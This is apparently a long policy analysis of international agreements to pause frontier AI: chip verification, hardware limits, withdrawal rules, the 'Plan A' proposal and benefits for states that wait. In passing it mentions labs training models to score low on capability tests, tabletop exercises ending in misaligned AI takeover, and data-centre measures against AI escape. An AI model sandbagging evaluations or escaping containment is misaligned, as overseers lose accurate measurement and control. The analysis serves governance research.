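Most verification proposals start with chips because frontier training needs so many of them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, identifies compute as one of the most promising things to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work. Governments would declare their data centres, and inspectors would count the chips, track new ones from the factory and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

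Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing by re-running a sample of each data centre's recorded work in a facility that both sides trusted. If the verified work accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection would help reveal work missing from the records. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed agreement, a credible concern could also trigger a special inspection within 24 hours.

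In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of these methods needed years of development, but that inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin School, gives a somewhat more optimistic estimate. It finds that rules for AI in data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort, including building special hardware and a shared data centre.

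By 2026 some of this hardware was at the pilot stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a design in which rivals don't have to trust the same chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a system to re-run work from a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing its methods on racks of H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. Amodo makes such equipment, so it has an interest in presenting the field as promising. Both projects also involve only racks of servers, whereas a national stock contains millions of chips.

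Gan's cost of monitoring includes only the resources it uses up. It leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn a state's secrets, which is one reason arms-control agreements are rare. Software may have an advantage over human inspectors. Lawfare points out that both sides can examine a program in advance and confirm that it will record only what it needs, whereas nobody can make an inspector forget what they saw. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the idea.

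Research is harder to check than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that testing ideas takes compute, which inspectors could monitor, but it also predicts that AI will automate much of this research. Interviews with researchers would then reveal less, and inspectors would have to rely more on compute checks.

Inspections could be useful even if they never caught anyone, because they would force a secret programme to stay small. In Gan's model, the follower breaks out with all of its compute. Suppose instead that a rival has as much compute as the leader and starts six months behind, but can hide only a tenth of its chips. By Gan's formula without diffusion, it would take 11.3 months to catch up, compared with 4.4 if it used all of them. An agreement that otherwise could not have begun would hold for about 11 months. If inspectors also tracked every new chip,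 the hidden stock would stop growing and the window would stop shrinking.

This would not stop a state from openly ordering its declared data centres to start training. Inspectors would notice at once, but the outcome would depend on how fast the other side could respond.

### Limits built into the chips

A treaty could also require hardware that blocks AI chips from doing forbidden work. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two kinds of agreement. In one, a secure processor beside each AI chip only reports what the chip has done. In the other, the processor enforces rules that no state can change alone, such as a cap on the size of training runs.

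If an agreement relies on reporting alone, every state can turn its large data centres to forbidden training the day the agreement fails. Rules enforced by the chips themselves would prevent this sudden collapse by keeping most of that compute unavailable for such training. But if one state secretly found a way round the rules, it could train freely while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

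Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to weigh these dangers. Let v be the value of winning a race, relative to the value of keeping the agreement. Let p be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. Losing is worth nothing. Neither side gains by defecting if

v(1 − p)q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 74%. If winning is worth twice as much, q has to be below 56%. The model assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie accept that this can make defection look less tempting than it is.

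If an agreement relies only on reporting, the other side can respond as soon as it learns of a defection, so q stays close to 50%. If the agreement uses enforced rules, the other side first has to unlock its own chips, and q could be much higher. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable in most cases. Gan's results support this, since each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

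The exception is a case where a state could win within hours or days of breaking the rules. The other side would then have no time to respond, so only limits that worked in advance would help. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find this scenario very plausible.

Enforced rules would also give each state power over the others. In one version, all the major states have to sign every update to the rules, so a state that resumed training first could refuse to sign the update that released a waiting state's chips.

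### How much notice a departing state should give

A state can also leave openly by giving notice. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which matches the shortest time in which a country outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre, judging by the record so far. The fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

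The US and China would keep their data centres during the halt, so either could start a training run soon after its notice expired, without having to build new ones. The four-month notice period would still give the other side time to prepare, and if that side immediately gave its own notice, the two would restart almost together. The notice period therefore protects states that watch each other closely and can decide quickly.

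Earlier treaties vary widely in how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. New START and the Biological Weapons Convention set three months, START six months, the Paris Agreement a year and the Washington Naval Treaty two years. Even after a state gives notice, other members may dispute whether it has left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it before the notice ran out, and withdrew again in 2003. Finke notes that many other members don't recognise the second withdrawal.

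The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes an agreement that would be much harder to leave. Over 12 months, a departing state would have to help neutralise its own large chip clusters. If it later raced to build superintelligence, the remaining members could impose sanctions, then use cyber operations, and finally seize or disable its hardware.

A 12-month notice period would be longer than a six-month head start, so a state waiting its turn could not resume training earlier by withdrawing. But a government that had decided to race would be more likely to leave without notice, or refuse to sign in the first place, than to stay and help dismantle its own data centres.

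### The danger of idle compute

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a pause could make a breakout far more dangerous. Plan A holds back AI software from about 2030 but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the plan's developers' estimate that ten times the compute makes a surge of recursive acceleration about five times as fast. On that estimate, a surge that would have taken a year without the added compute would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

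Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies may keep developing new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke out could apply all the banned algorithms at once.

The exact speeds are doubtful. Gan's square-root rule would shrink a year to about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong also objected that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take the same time however many chips a lab has. Still, even a surge of several weeks would leave far less time than the months in Gan's model and would make the case for enforced limits much stronger.

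Plan A would let each side destroy the other's compute. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular coded messages from the rival. Forethought's essay raises several doubts, including that detection might take days, by which time the surge could be over, and that the cheating state might have copied its new models elsewhere before it lost its data centres.

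Davidson worries most that the other side would choose not to act. If the US cheated, China would have to accept the loss of its own data centres as well in order to respond. Each country would be left with a protected reserve, and China's compute would fall from about half of the American total to a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. A president might hesitate for a few days, which could be too long.

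A state could also use its power to destroy a rival's compute when nobody had cheated. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* gives the example of a China that depends less on AI chips than the US does and might shut down everyone's compute to gain an economic advantage. Plan A's developers put the chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

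The strength of the objection depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If uncontrolled development were almost certain to end in disaster, a faster surge would make little difference. But if the risk were 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a surge, building up chips during a pause could create the danger the deal was meant to avoid.

Davidson would therefore begin by stopping the construction of chip factories and data centres and letting software improve slowly. States could add compute later if they needed it, but they would be very reluctant to scrap existing data centres. The main drawback is that safety may be easier with more compute, because labs could use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Better software would also leak to secret programmes more easily than chips would. Forethought's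 essay leaves open which approach is safer overall, but leans towards letting software improve first.

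## Limits on the state that resumes first

A waiting state has less reason to cheat if it expects little harm from the other state's head start. The state that resumes first could reduce the expected harm by accepting limits that shrink its lead or make the lead harder to use. No state has accepted such limits on AI, so the evidence comes from formal models, written proposals and tabletop exercises. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes the most detailed limits, though it applies them equally to the US and China.

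### Slowing the first state's research

A capability ceiling would bar the first state from training models beyond an agreed score on a set of tests until a fixed date or until the waiting state caught up. A cap on research compute would limit the share of chips its companies could use for research and training, and they would mostly use the rest to serve customers. An older-model rule would restrict which AI models could help with research, but not how companies used their chips. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

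Gan's equation for progress gives a rough estimate of how much of the lead each limit would remove. The table again assumes two equal states, a six-month head start, an 18-month path to the end point and no copying. It also assumes that the limits apply only during the head start and that labs otherwise use half of their compute for research.

| Limit during the head start | Gap when the second state resumes | Second state's delay at the finish | Gap when the first state finishes |
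|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 2.4 months | 0.48 |
| Older-model rule | 0.09 | 2.1 months | 0.45 |
| Research share of at most 20% | 0.06 | 1.5 months | 0.36 |
| Capability ceiling at 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.2 months | 0.32 |
| Research share of at most 5% | 0.03 | 0.7 months | 0.22 |

The first state would reach the ceiling at 0.05 after about three and a half months. If the ceiling stayed there until the second state reached it in month 8.5, the first state would lose its lead.

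The older-model rule has very little effect here. After a halt of more than nine months, every existing model would be old enough to use, so the first state's labs could use their best ones from the first day. The rule would matter more if the halt began later. If the halt froze both states at 0.5 on Gan's index and gave the first state no extra compute, that state would need 4.7 months to reach the end point under the rule and 2.9 months without it, both shorter than the head start.

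A cap on research compute looks more useful. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guesses that limiting research and training to 20% of compute would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Gan's square-root rule gives 37%. But a percentage cap does little to protect a much weaker rival. If the US has nine times China's compute, a fifth of the American stock is almost twice everything China has. A waiting state that far behind would want a limit on the total amount of research compute.

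The cap is also the easiest of these limits to check, because inspectors need to know only roughly what kind of work each data centre is doing. A lab could get round it by paying an outside company to generate training data on "customer" chips, or by training on its records of what customers did. Lifland and colleagues would forbid both.

To enforce a ceiling, inspectors would have to test the first state's unreleased models. A lab might train a model to do badly on the tests, though Lifland and colleagues think inspectors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested skills. A lab could also break the ceiling by accident, since a training run can produce a stronger model than anyone expected. The older-model rule is even more intrusive, because someone would have to read what the AI was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

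The first state would probably resist the ceiling most, because it takes away what the state hoped to gain by going first. The research cap is a smaller loss, at least for companies that can sell the output of the chips it frees.

### If the rival doesn't slow down

Limits like these can backfire when only one side observes them. Gan simulates a leader that follows various rules while a follower, six months behind, races at full speed. Under one rule, a monthly risk ceiling, the leader slows down whenever its chance of causing a catastrophe that month would exceed a set level, and moves the spare compute to safety research.

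| Leader's rule | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends all danger | Chance if it does not | Leader's shortest catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% | 1.5 months |
| Older-model rule | 87% | 97% | 3.9 months |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% | 4.5 months |

Both rules reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, from 75% to 65% under the risk ceiling and to 68% under the older-model rule. But they slow the leader mainly near the end of its path, when its models are most dangerous. The follower, which has done less safety research, then nearly catches up, with very capable models of its own. Its contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the risk ceiling and 36 under the older-model rule. A constant cap on research spreads the delay over the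 whole path, and the version in the table also includes much more safety work.

Lifland and colleagues prefer a risk ceiling to a compute cap partly because the ceiling slows development in its later stages, when they think extra time is most valuable. Their preference fits Gan's result if both states comply with the ceiling, but a compute cap looks better if the rival is racing.

The increases also depend on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country finishes. Without that assumption, the risk ceiling makes almost no difference and the older-model rule lowers the risk slightly. In a staggered resumption, the waiting state also isn't supposed to be racing. Gan's figures are therefore a warning about what could happen later if the waiting state breaks out, or if it resumes without the limits that still bind the first state. A first state could reasonably refuse a risk ceiling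 unless the waiting state promised to observe the same one when its turn came.

### A duty to do equal safety research

Both states could also promise to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify both the research and the halt. In Gan's model, this makes the halt last longer. If the follower matches the leader's safety research throughout a 36-month pause, instead of learning at half the leader's rate, the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 2.3% to 1.6%.

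Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the agreement game, where the assumed risk under a pause falls from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the value of the pause to each state from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is slightly less tempting and both states are willing to pay slightly more for monitoring. The agreement now needs a response window of only 5.4 months instead of 6.9, so it holds until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Checking the safety work would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer if that cost rises by less than 27%.

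The extra six and a half months come from applying a simulated percentage to an invented risk figure, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The effect is larger when AI advances more slowly. In a version where the full-speed path takes 36 months, the follower's weaker safety work causes most of the remaining risk. If the follower matches the leader's safety work, the total risk falls from 10.3% to 1.5%, and the agreement holds through month 31.7.

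During a head start, a duty to spend compute on safety research would shrink the lead only if the chips came out of capability research. If a lab cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 30%, progress would slow by about 23%. The main difficulty is checking that work labelled "safety research" really is that, since much of it also advances capabilities.

Lifland and colleagues propose making companies publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that secretly used that compute to improve its models would then pay for the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor. But a company might also keep its newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The proposal therefore starts with 5% of compute, allows some approved secrets, and raises the share to perhaps 25% if it works.

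### Publishing how models are trained

Plan A goes much further and opens nearly all AI research. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR researcher on Planned Obsolescence, explains the idea. Roughly, anyone can see what a lab's own researchers see and run the experiments they can run. Customders' data and the model weights stay protected, and even the researchers can't see the weights.

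Publication shortens the lead by speeding up diffusion. If it doubled the rate at which a follower closes the gap, the first state would lose half its lead in 3.3 months instead of 6.5 once both were training. The lasting lead that comes from faster research would also halve, from six months to three in the simple version of Gan's model. Full openness would probably reduce the lead further, because the waiting state could study the recipes throughout the head start and use the best one in its first training run. The first state would keep its finished models, its practical experience and any advantage in chips.

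Partial publication would be hard to check. A lab could leave out the step that made a method work, and a state forbidden to train frontier models couldn't test the published version by following it. Plan A avoids this problem by letting outsiders run experiments and by putting the logs of research data centres online in real time.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he prefers letting rival companies read a lab's logs over monthly visits by government auditors, since a lab could do a lot between visits and present dangerous work as harmless. Rivals would read the logs closely, and they have the expertise and motive to report a violation. In about two of his team's tabletop exercises, governments limited compute without opening the research. They made little progress on alignment, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. A few games played by people who mostly share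 the same assumptions are weak evidence, but the failure seems plausible.

The US has strong reasons to refuse openness. Kokotajlo describes it as a serious concession to China, because the US would give up its lead in algorithms. The METR researcher adds that companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets, and expects governments to settle for outside auditing instead. The size of the concession depends on how well American labs can keep secrets. If Chinese intelligence already takes most of what matters, as Kokotajlo assumes, publication gives away much less.

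Open research also informs people outside the agreement. When the AI Futures Project announced the plan on an online forum, a commenter worried that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then no longer help. The commenter wanted Chinese and American officials to sit in each other's labs and share the discoveries only with each other.

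Another reader objected that if both governments knew of such an algorithm and could run it on hidden chips, each could defect without the other noticing. Kokotajlo was open to tighter secrecy if governments wanted it, but thought that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder to judge the risks. For a deal between two states that distrust each other, openness seems more stable than secrecy as long as dangerous AI still needs a great many chips. If it stops needing them, neither looks stable.

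### Inspectors and the secrets they see

Inspectors from the waiting states make the other limits believable but don't directly shrink a lead. They may also take knowledge home. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that would assure a rival of compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan cites them but leaves out this security risk, so the actual burden of monitoring could be well above the value that produces month 18.9.

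Inspection is a greater problem for AI than for missiles in one respect, because it may reveal how the technology is made. An inspector who counts missile launchers learns where they are, which could help an attacker, but doesn't learn how to build a better missile. An inspector who checks whether a training run stays within a ceiling may see the training method, which is a large part of what the first state wants to protect. Counting chips or measuring the share used for research reveals less. A first state might therefore accept a blunt limit with light inspection sooner than a precise one with deep inspection, even if the blunt limit reduced its lead more.

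METR's experience with AI companies in the United States suggests how difficult deep inspection would be. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance by tying it to a specific danger. According to Planned Obsolescence, it could not make open-ended requests, such as asking for a full description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything before publication. These companies had volunteered to help an American nonprofit, and they would presumably be more guarded with Chinese officials.

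### Limits on military use

A promise not to use new models for war would leave the capability gap unchanged but make it less dangerous to rivals. The precedents are modest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this agreement the most significant result of the two countries' first AI talks. The Trump–Xi pledge of November 2026 on human involvement in military operations is broader. Both pledges concern who makes a decision, so neither would stop the state that resumes first from using a better model to plan an attack or find flaws in a rival's networks.

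A stronger limit would bar the armed forces from using models trained during the head start until the waiting states had resumed. Outsiders couldn't check this once copies were running on secret military networks, and no army would let a rival watch what it asked its AI. Plan A's open research wouldn't help much, because Kokotajlo wants the data centres that serve customers to stay private, and those customers could include a defence ministry.

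It would be more practical to control where the new models are kept. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes data centres with network links so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and with guards who search people for storage devices. Plan A uses these measures to stop an AI from escaping, but they could also keep a new model out of military hands. Waiting states could inspect the links and the doors without seeing the training method. If the centres also served no outside users until the waiting states resumed, the first state would probably refuse the arrangement, because its companies would have no new model to sell and it would gain almost nothing except research experience.

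### Chips that a rival can disable

Plan A's last safeguard is a set of shutdown codes and foreign sites that let each side disable the other's new data centres if the agreement collapses. It would not reduce either side's lead while the deal lasts, but after a collapse it would remove much of the speed that new compute had added. Under Gan's square-root rule, losing the new chips would cut research speed by 38% if compute had grown 2.6-fold in one year, and by 75% if it had doubled every six months for two years.

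A waiting state could check the location of a data centre much more easily than the reliability of a shutdown code. The first state has an obvious objection, since exposed data centres would leave a growing part of its economy vulnerable to a rival. Friedman adds that they could encourage a rival to seize or sabotage them first, or lead it to destroy them in a false alarm. Unlike the weapons that nuclear deterrence relies on, the chips in these data centres couldn't survive an attack.

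In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo replies that the high cost is meant to stop governments from destroying chips over a tariff dispute, but not over a rival's dash to superintelligence. He accepts Davidson's point that governments might still not act, for instance if a future president announced that American labs had found a safe path and others were only moderately worried. But he thinks even this would be safer than today's race, because it would follow several years of slower and more open work.

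Tom Davidson of Forethought proposes keeping a country's armed forces away from its data centres abroad, so that it couldn't defend them after cheating. This arrangement gets harder with a third power, because if Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the US would have to rely on China to disable them.

The safeguard also reverses only part of the progress, because a waiting state that had learned the first state's algorithms would keep them after both sides lost their chips. If the US were open about its methods and both sides' compute were then disabled, China could end up closer to the US than it was before the deal.

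### What Plan A leaves to compete over

Plan A aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the plan, the world resumes training under open research after long negotiations, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. From the early 2030s, the US and China then raise a capability ceiling at the same time and rate, as Astral Codex Ten explains, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.

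As long as the deal holds, training first loses most of its value, because a lab that reached the ceiling early would have to stop there and its rivals would have its methods. Kokotajlo argues that a six-month gap would no longer matter much, because such a gap is dangerous only when AI is rapidly improving itself. The main exception is a secret programme. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. The AI Futures Project produced that estimate for its own plan. A much more efficient algorithm would shorten the time.

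If two states have equally capable models, the one with more chips can still run more copies. Kokotajlo correctly says that the US would keep its lead in compute under Plan A, but the lead would be much smaller. According to Forethought, the US would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, compared with 80% and 8% before the deal. Davidson worries that China, with its stronger industry, would then be well placed to win if the deal failed and nobody disabled the chips.

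Small differences in deployment could also add up. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of US and Chinese economies that start at the same size, with the US growing by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, the US economy would be nine times as large as China's. Plan A therefore has countries confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor, and use tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year.

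So states compete on compute and deployment instead, where progress is slower and easier to see. Data centres and factories take months or years to build, and other states can count them. But negotiators would have to set each state's share of compute by treaty, whereas today it depends on export controls and investment. The US would give up both its algorithms and most of its advantage in chips. Kokotajlo treats the exact shares as a matter for bargaining. Agreeing on them may well be the hardest part of the deal, because they determine which state is stronger for as long as the ceiling lasts.

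### Who decides when to raise the ceiling

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that Plan A explains in detail how states would watch and punish one another but not how they would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators find the work acceptable, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

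The critic objects that agreements exist to replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Without a procedure, a government that signed would face repeated crises that could end in the loss of its own data centres. The critic also suspects that the omission is deliberate, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither government would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

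One of the plan's developers replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. Even without it, the developer argued, open research and the power to disable compute would improve on the present situation, in which states have neither.

The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing, because giving a rival a switch for one's economy is a definite danger, while the danger from AI is vague and uncertain. Governments would also find it harder to know when to use the switch. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a government would learn of a runaway AI project from experts who often disagree.

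The developer's reply fairly defends Plan A as an improvement on an open race, but it doesn't answer the objection about signing. A staggered resumption would need clear procedures even more, because someone would have to decide whether the first state's newest model had exceeded the ceiling and whether the waiting state could resume. If the first state could decide either question alone, the limits wouldn't reassure the other states.

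A default rule could settle part of this without a tiebreaker. If the ceiling stayed in place until both states agreed to raise it, neither could move ahead alone. But if the waiting state's permission to resume also required both states' agreement, the first state could block it. That permission would have to take effect on a fixed date unless both agreed to postpone it.

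## Access, payment and guarantees for states that wait

Limits make a head start less threatening to the states that wait. The first state can also make waiting more valuable by offering a guaranteed date, access to its models, money, chips or protection. But it makes these offers while it needs the other states' consent, and it may no longer need that consent by the time it has to deliver. No state has yet made such an offer over AI. The evidence comes from formal models, written proposals and older treaties, mainly the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

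### When a promise to share would survive

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two powers each control 10 units of resources. If one gains a decisive lead, it ends up with 10,000 units and the other with 1. Both value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, the race is worth no more to either power than a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather sign a deal that gives each of them 5,000.

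A power with a chance p of winning values the race at 10^(4p) units. It prefers an even split if that value is below 5,000, which is true for p up to about 92%. Both powers therefore prefer an even split when each has between an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

The same formula shows when the first state would break the deal. Suppose the two powers sign at even odds and the head start then raises the first state's chance of winning to 90%. Racing is now worth 3,981 units to it, so it still prefers the promised 5,000. At 95%, racing is worth 6,310, and it does better by breaking the deal. A waiting state might be wise to ask for less than half, because a less equal deal would last longer. If the first state were due 8,000 units, it would keep its promise until its chance of winning passed 97%, and the waiting state's 2,000 would still be 20 times what the race was worth to it at the start.

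These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how governments value resources. If the first state valued every unit of resources equally, it would abandon an even split as soon as its chances rose above 50 percent.

Forethought doubts that reputational damage or the threat of sanctions would restrain a state that could win outright. One alternative is to keep the two sides growing in proportion, so that neither can gain a decisive lead by cheating once. Another is to renegotiate in stages, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. But whichever side is stronger at the review will get better terms, so both may race to be stronger by then. A waiting state should therefore be wary of leaving its terms to a conference held during the head start. It is safer with benefits that it already holds when the head start begins, or that it can take without the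 first state's help.

### A date to resume

A fixed latest date for resuming is a guarantee of the second kind. A waiting state with its own chips and staff can start training when the date arrives, and the first state could stop it only by threatening or attacking it.

The date is worth much more if the waiting state may keep building data centres in the meantime. In the earlier calculation for two equal states, this construction cut the delay at the finish from six months to 2.4 months. If the agreement also puts locks on AI chips, those locks need to expire by default on the date.

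A fixed date may arrive before training is safe. Finke rates time limits as easy to verify and well supported by precedent, but poor at tracking whether the danger has passed. Companies would also use the last months to prepare, and anyone who wanted to influence the decision on renewal would know when to apply pressure. Finke proposes a five-year agreement that the parties can extend by two years if they can't agree on the conditions for relaxing it.

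In a staggered resumption, the waiting state would lose most of its guarantee if its start date could be postponed while the first state kept training. A fairer rule would let the parties postpone the date only if the first state stopped training too. The first state would then have no reason to exaggerate the danger, and the parties could still postpone the date if the danger were real.

### A right to resume early

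The agreement could also release the waiting state from its commitment immediately if the first state broke its limits. International law already lets a state suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it must normally give three months' notice, half the length of a six-month head start. If the other state objects, the two must then seek a settlement.

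The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a faster mechanism. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, United Nations sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

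Lack of recognition would matter less for a right to train, because a waiting state doesn't need anyone else to enforce it. The larger risk is that a state that wanted to resume anyway would abuse the right by looking for a violation to justify doing so. If the agreement set a ceiling on capabilities, there would be many ways to dispute whether a state had exceeded it. Requiring a finding from inspectors would help, but the accused state could prevent one by keeping the inspectors out, so refusing an inspection would also have to count as a breach.

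A country without frontier chips would gain little from a set date for resuming frontier training, or from permission to resume early, because it couldn't afford to do the training.

### Models, money and chips

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the inputs to AI development, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the proceeds. If a state believes it will receive such benefits, losing the race would harm it less, and it may decide to invest less in its own risky programme. But the researchers warn that the providers could renege, which could leave a country that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than if it had never received them.

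Sharing can also make a race worse. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which technology transfers narrow the gap, which improves the trailing state's chance of winning and so encourages it to compete. Sharing money is less risky in this way than sharing algorithms or chips, though a government can use money to buy chips if it can find a seller.

**Access to models** is the easiest benefit to withdraw. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways to provide it within an American-led alliance. Users could send queries to a model that runs elsewhere, or a licensed organisation in the partner country could receive the model and run it there. The supplier can cut off remote queries in seconds. A model running in the partner country would remain available after a dispute, but its weights would be stored there, and a rival could study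 them or train them further.

A neutral country might hold a copy of the model and release it if the first state cut off service. But the copy would go out of date, and promised updates would depend on the first state's goodwill. The first state would probably accept these risks for a close ally but not for its main competitor.

Money is easier to hand over in advance. A tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, paid for two quarters, would come to $3.4 billion. That would matter a great deal to many small countries but little to China, where Alibaba alone plans to invest many times as much in AI.

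The first state could deposit the money with a third party before it resumed training, and forfeit it if it broke the agreement. A waiting state would want the deposit held where the first state couldn't withdraw or freeze it. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, most of them held in Belgium.

**Chips** are a more valuable payment, and the hardest for Washington to make. If the US handed over a ninth of its stock, on Parrack's figures China's compute would double and the American advantage would fall to four to one. By Gan's equation, with the same rate of diffusion as before, the lasting American lead would shrink from six months to 4.5 months. The chips would be a convincing guarantee because the US could not easily take them back, but for the same reason China could use them in a breakout. The transfer would also run against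 American policy, which in late 2026 was moving towards tighter export controls.

Allies could receive chips on easier terms. Under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the alliance would first train a frontier model on the newest chips and then sell or transfer those chips to licensed organisations in member countries. Members would have to trust the leading state until they received the chips.

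### A seat in a joint project

A joint project would let waiting states take part in frontier training. The American-led version would start with a pilot in which members jointly buy a world-leading cluster and train a model on it. The pilot would need enough security to withstand spies from other states. The global project in the MIRI draft would also include China.

A seat in a joint project secures a state's access only to the extent that it gives that state control over the chips and the model. If the cluster is in the first state and run by its engineers, the other members can vote but can't stop their host from cutting off their access. They would be safer if the project divided its chips between countries and gave each member a current copy of the model, although this would also make theft easier.

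The United States was the dominant member of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, but gave up control of it. When Intelsat began in 1964, an American company held 61% of it. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, each country's share was based on its use of the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Western allies and many developing countries joined, but the Soviet Union did not join and founded a competing organisation with other communist states in 1971.

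China might respond in the same way. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks of AI and still prefer weaker AI they control to a stronger international project that exposes their research and limits their armed forces. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. A joint project therefore looks like a better offer for allies than for a near-equal rival.

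### Security guarantees

A nuclear-armed waiting state can already deter an invasion, but it might worry that the first state's AI would make its deterrent useless, and ask for a promise not to let that happen. The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the US and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the US left it in 2002, about a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Finke notes that President Bush cited the threat from terrorists and rogue states. Whatever the main motive, the stronger side left once its old rival could no longer match it, and a waiting state would fear the same outcome.

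Smaller states need protection more and have less power to enforce it. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, Russia, the US and Britain assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The US and Britain sent weapons but had never promised to fight.

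The American guarantee to South Korea has held up better. South Korea dropped a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure, and it still hosts more than 25,000 American troops. An attacker would have to fight them from the first day, so the US has in effect kept part of its promise in advance. This works between allies, but nobody expects China to host American soldiers as a reassurance.

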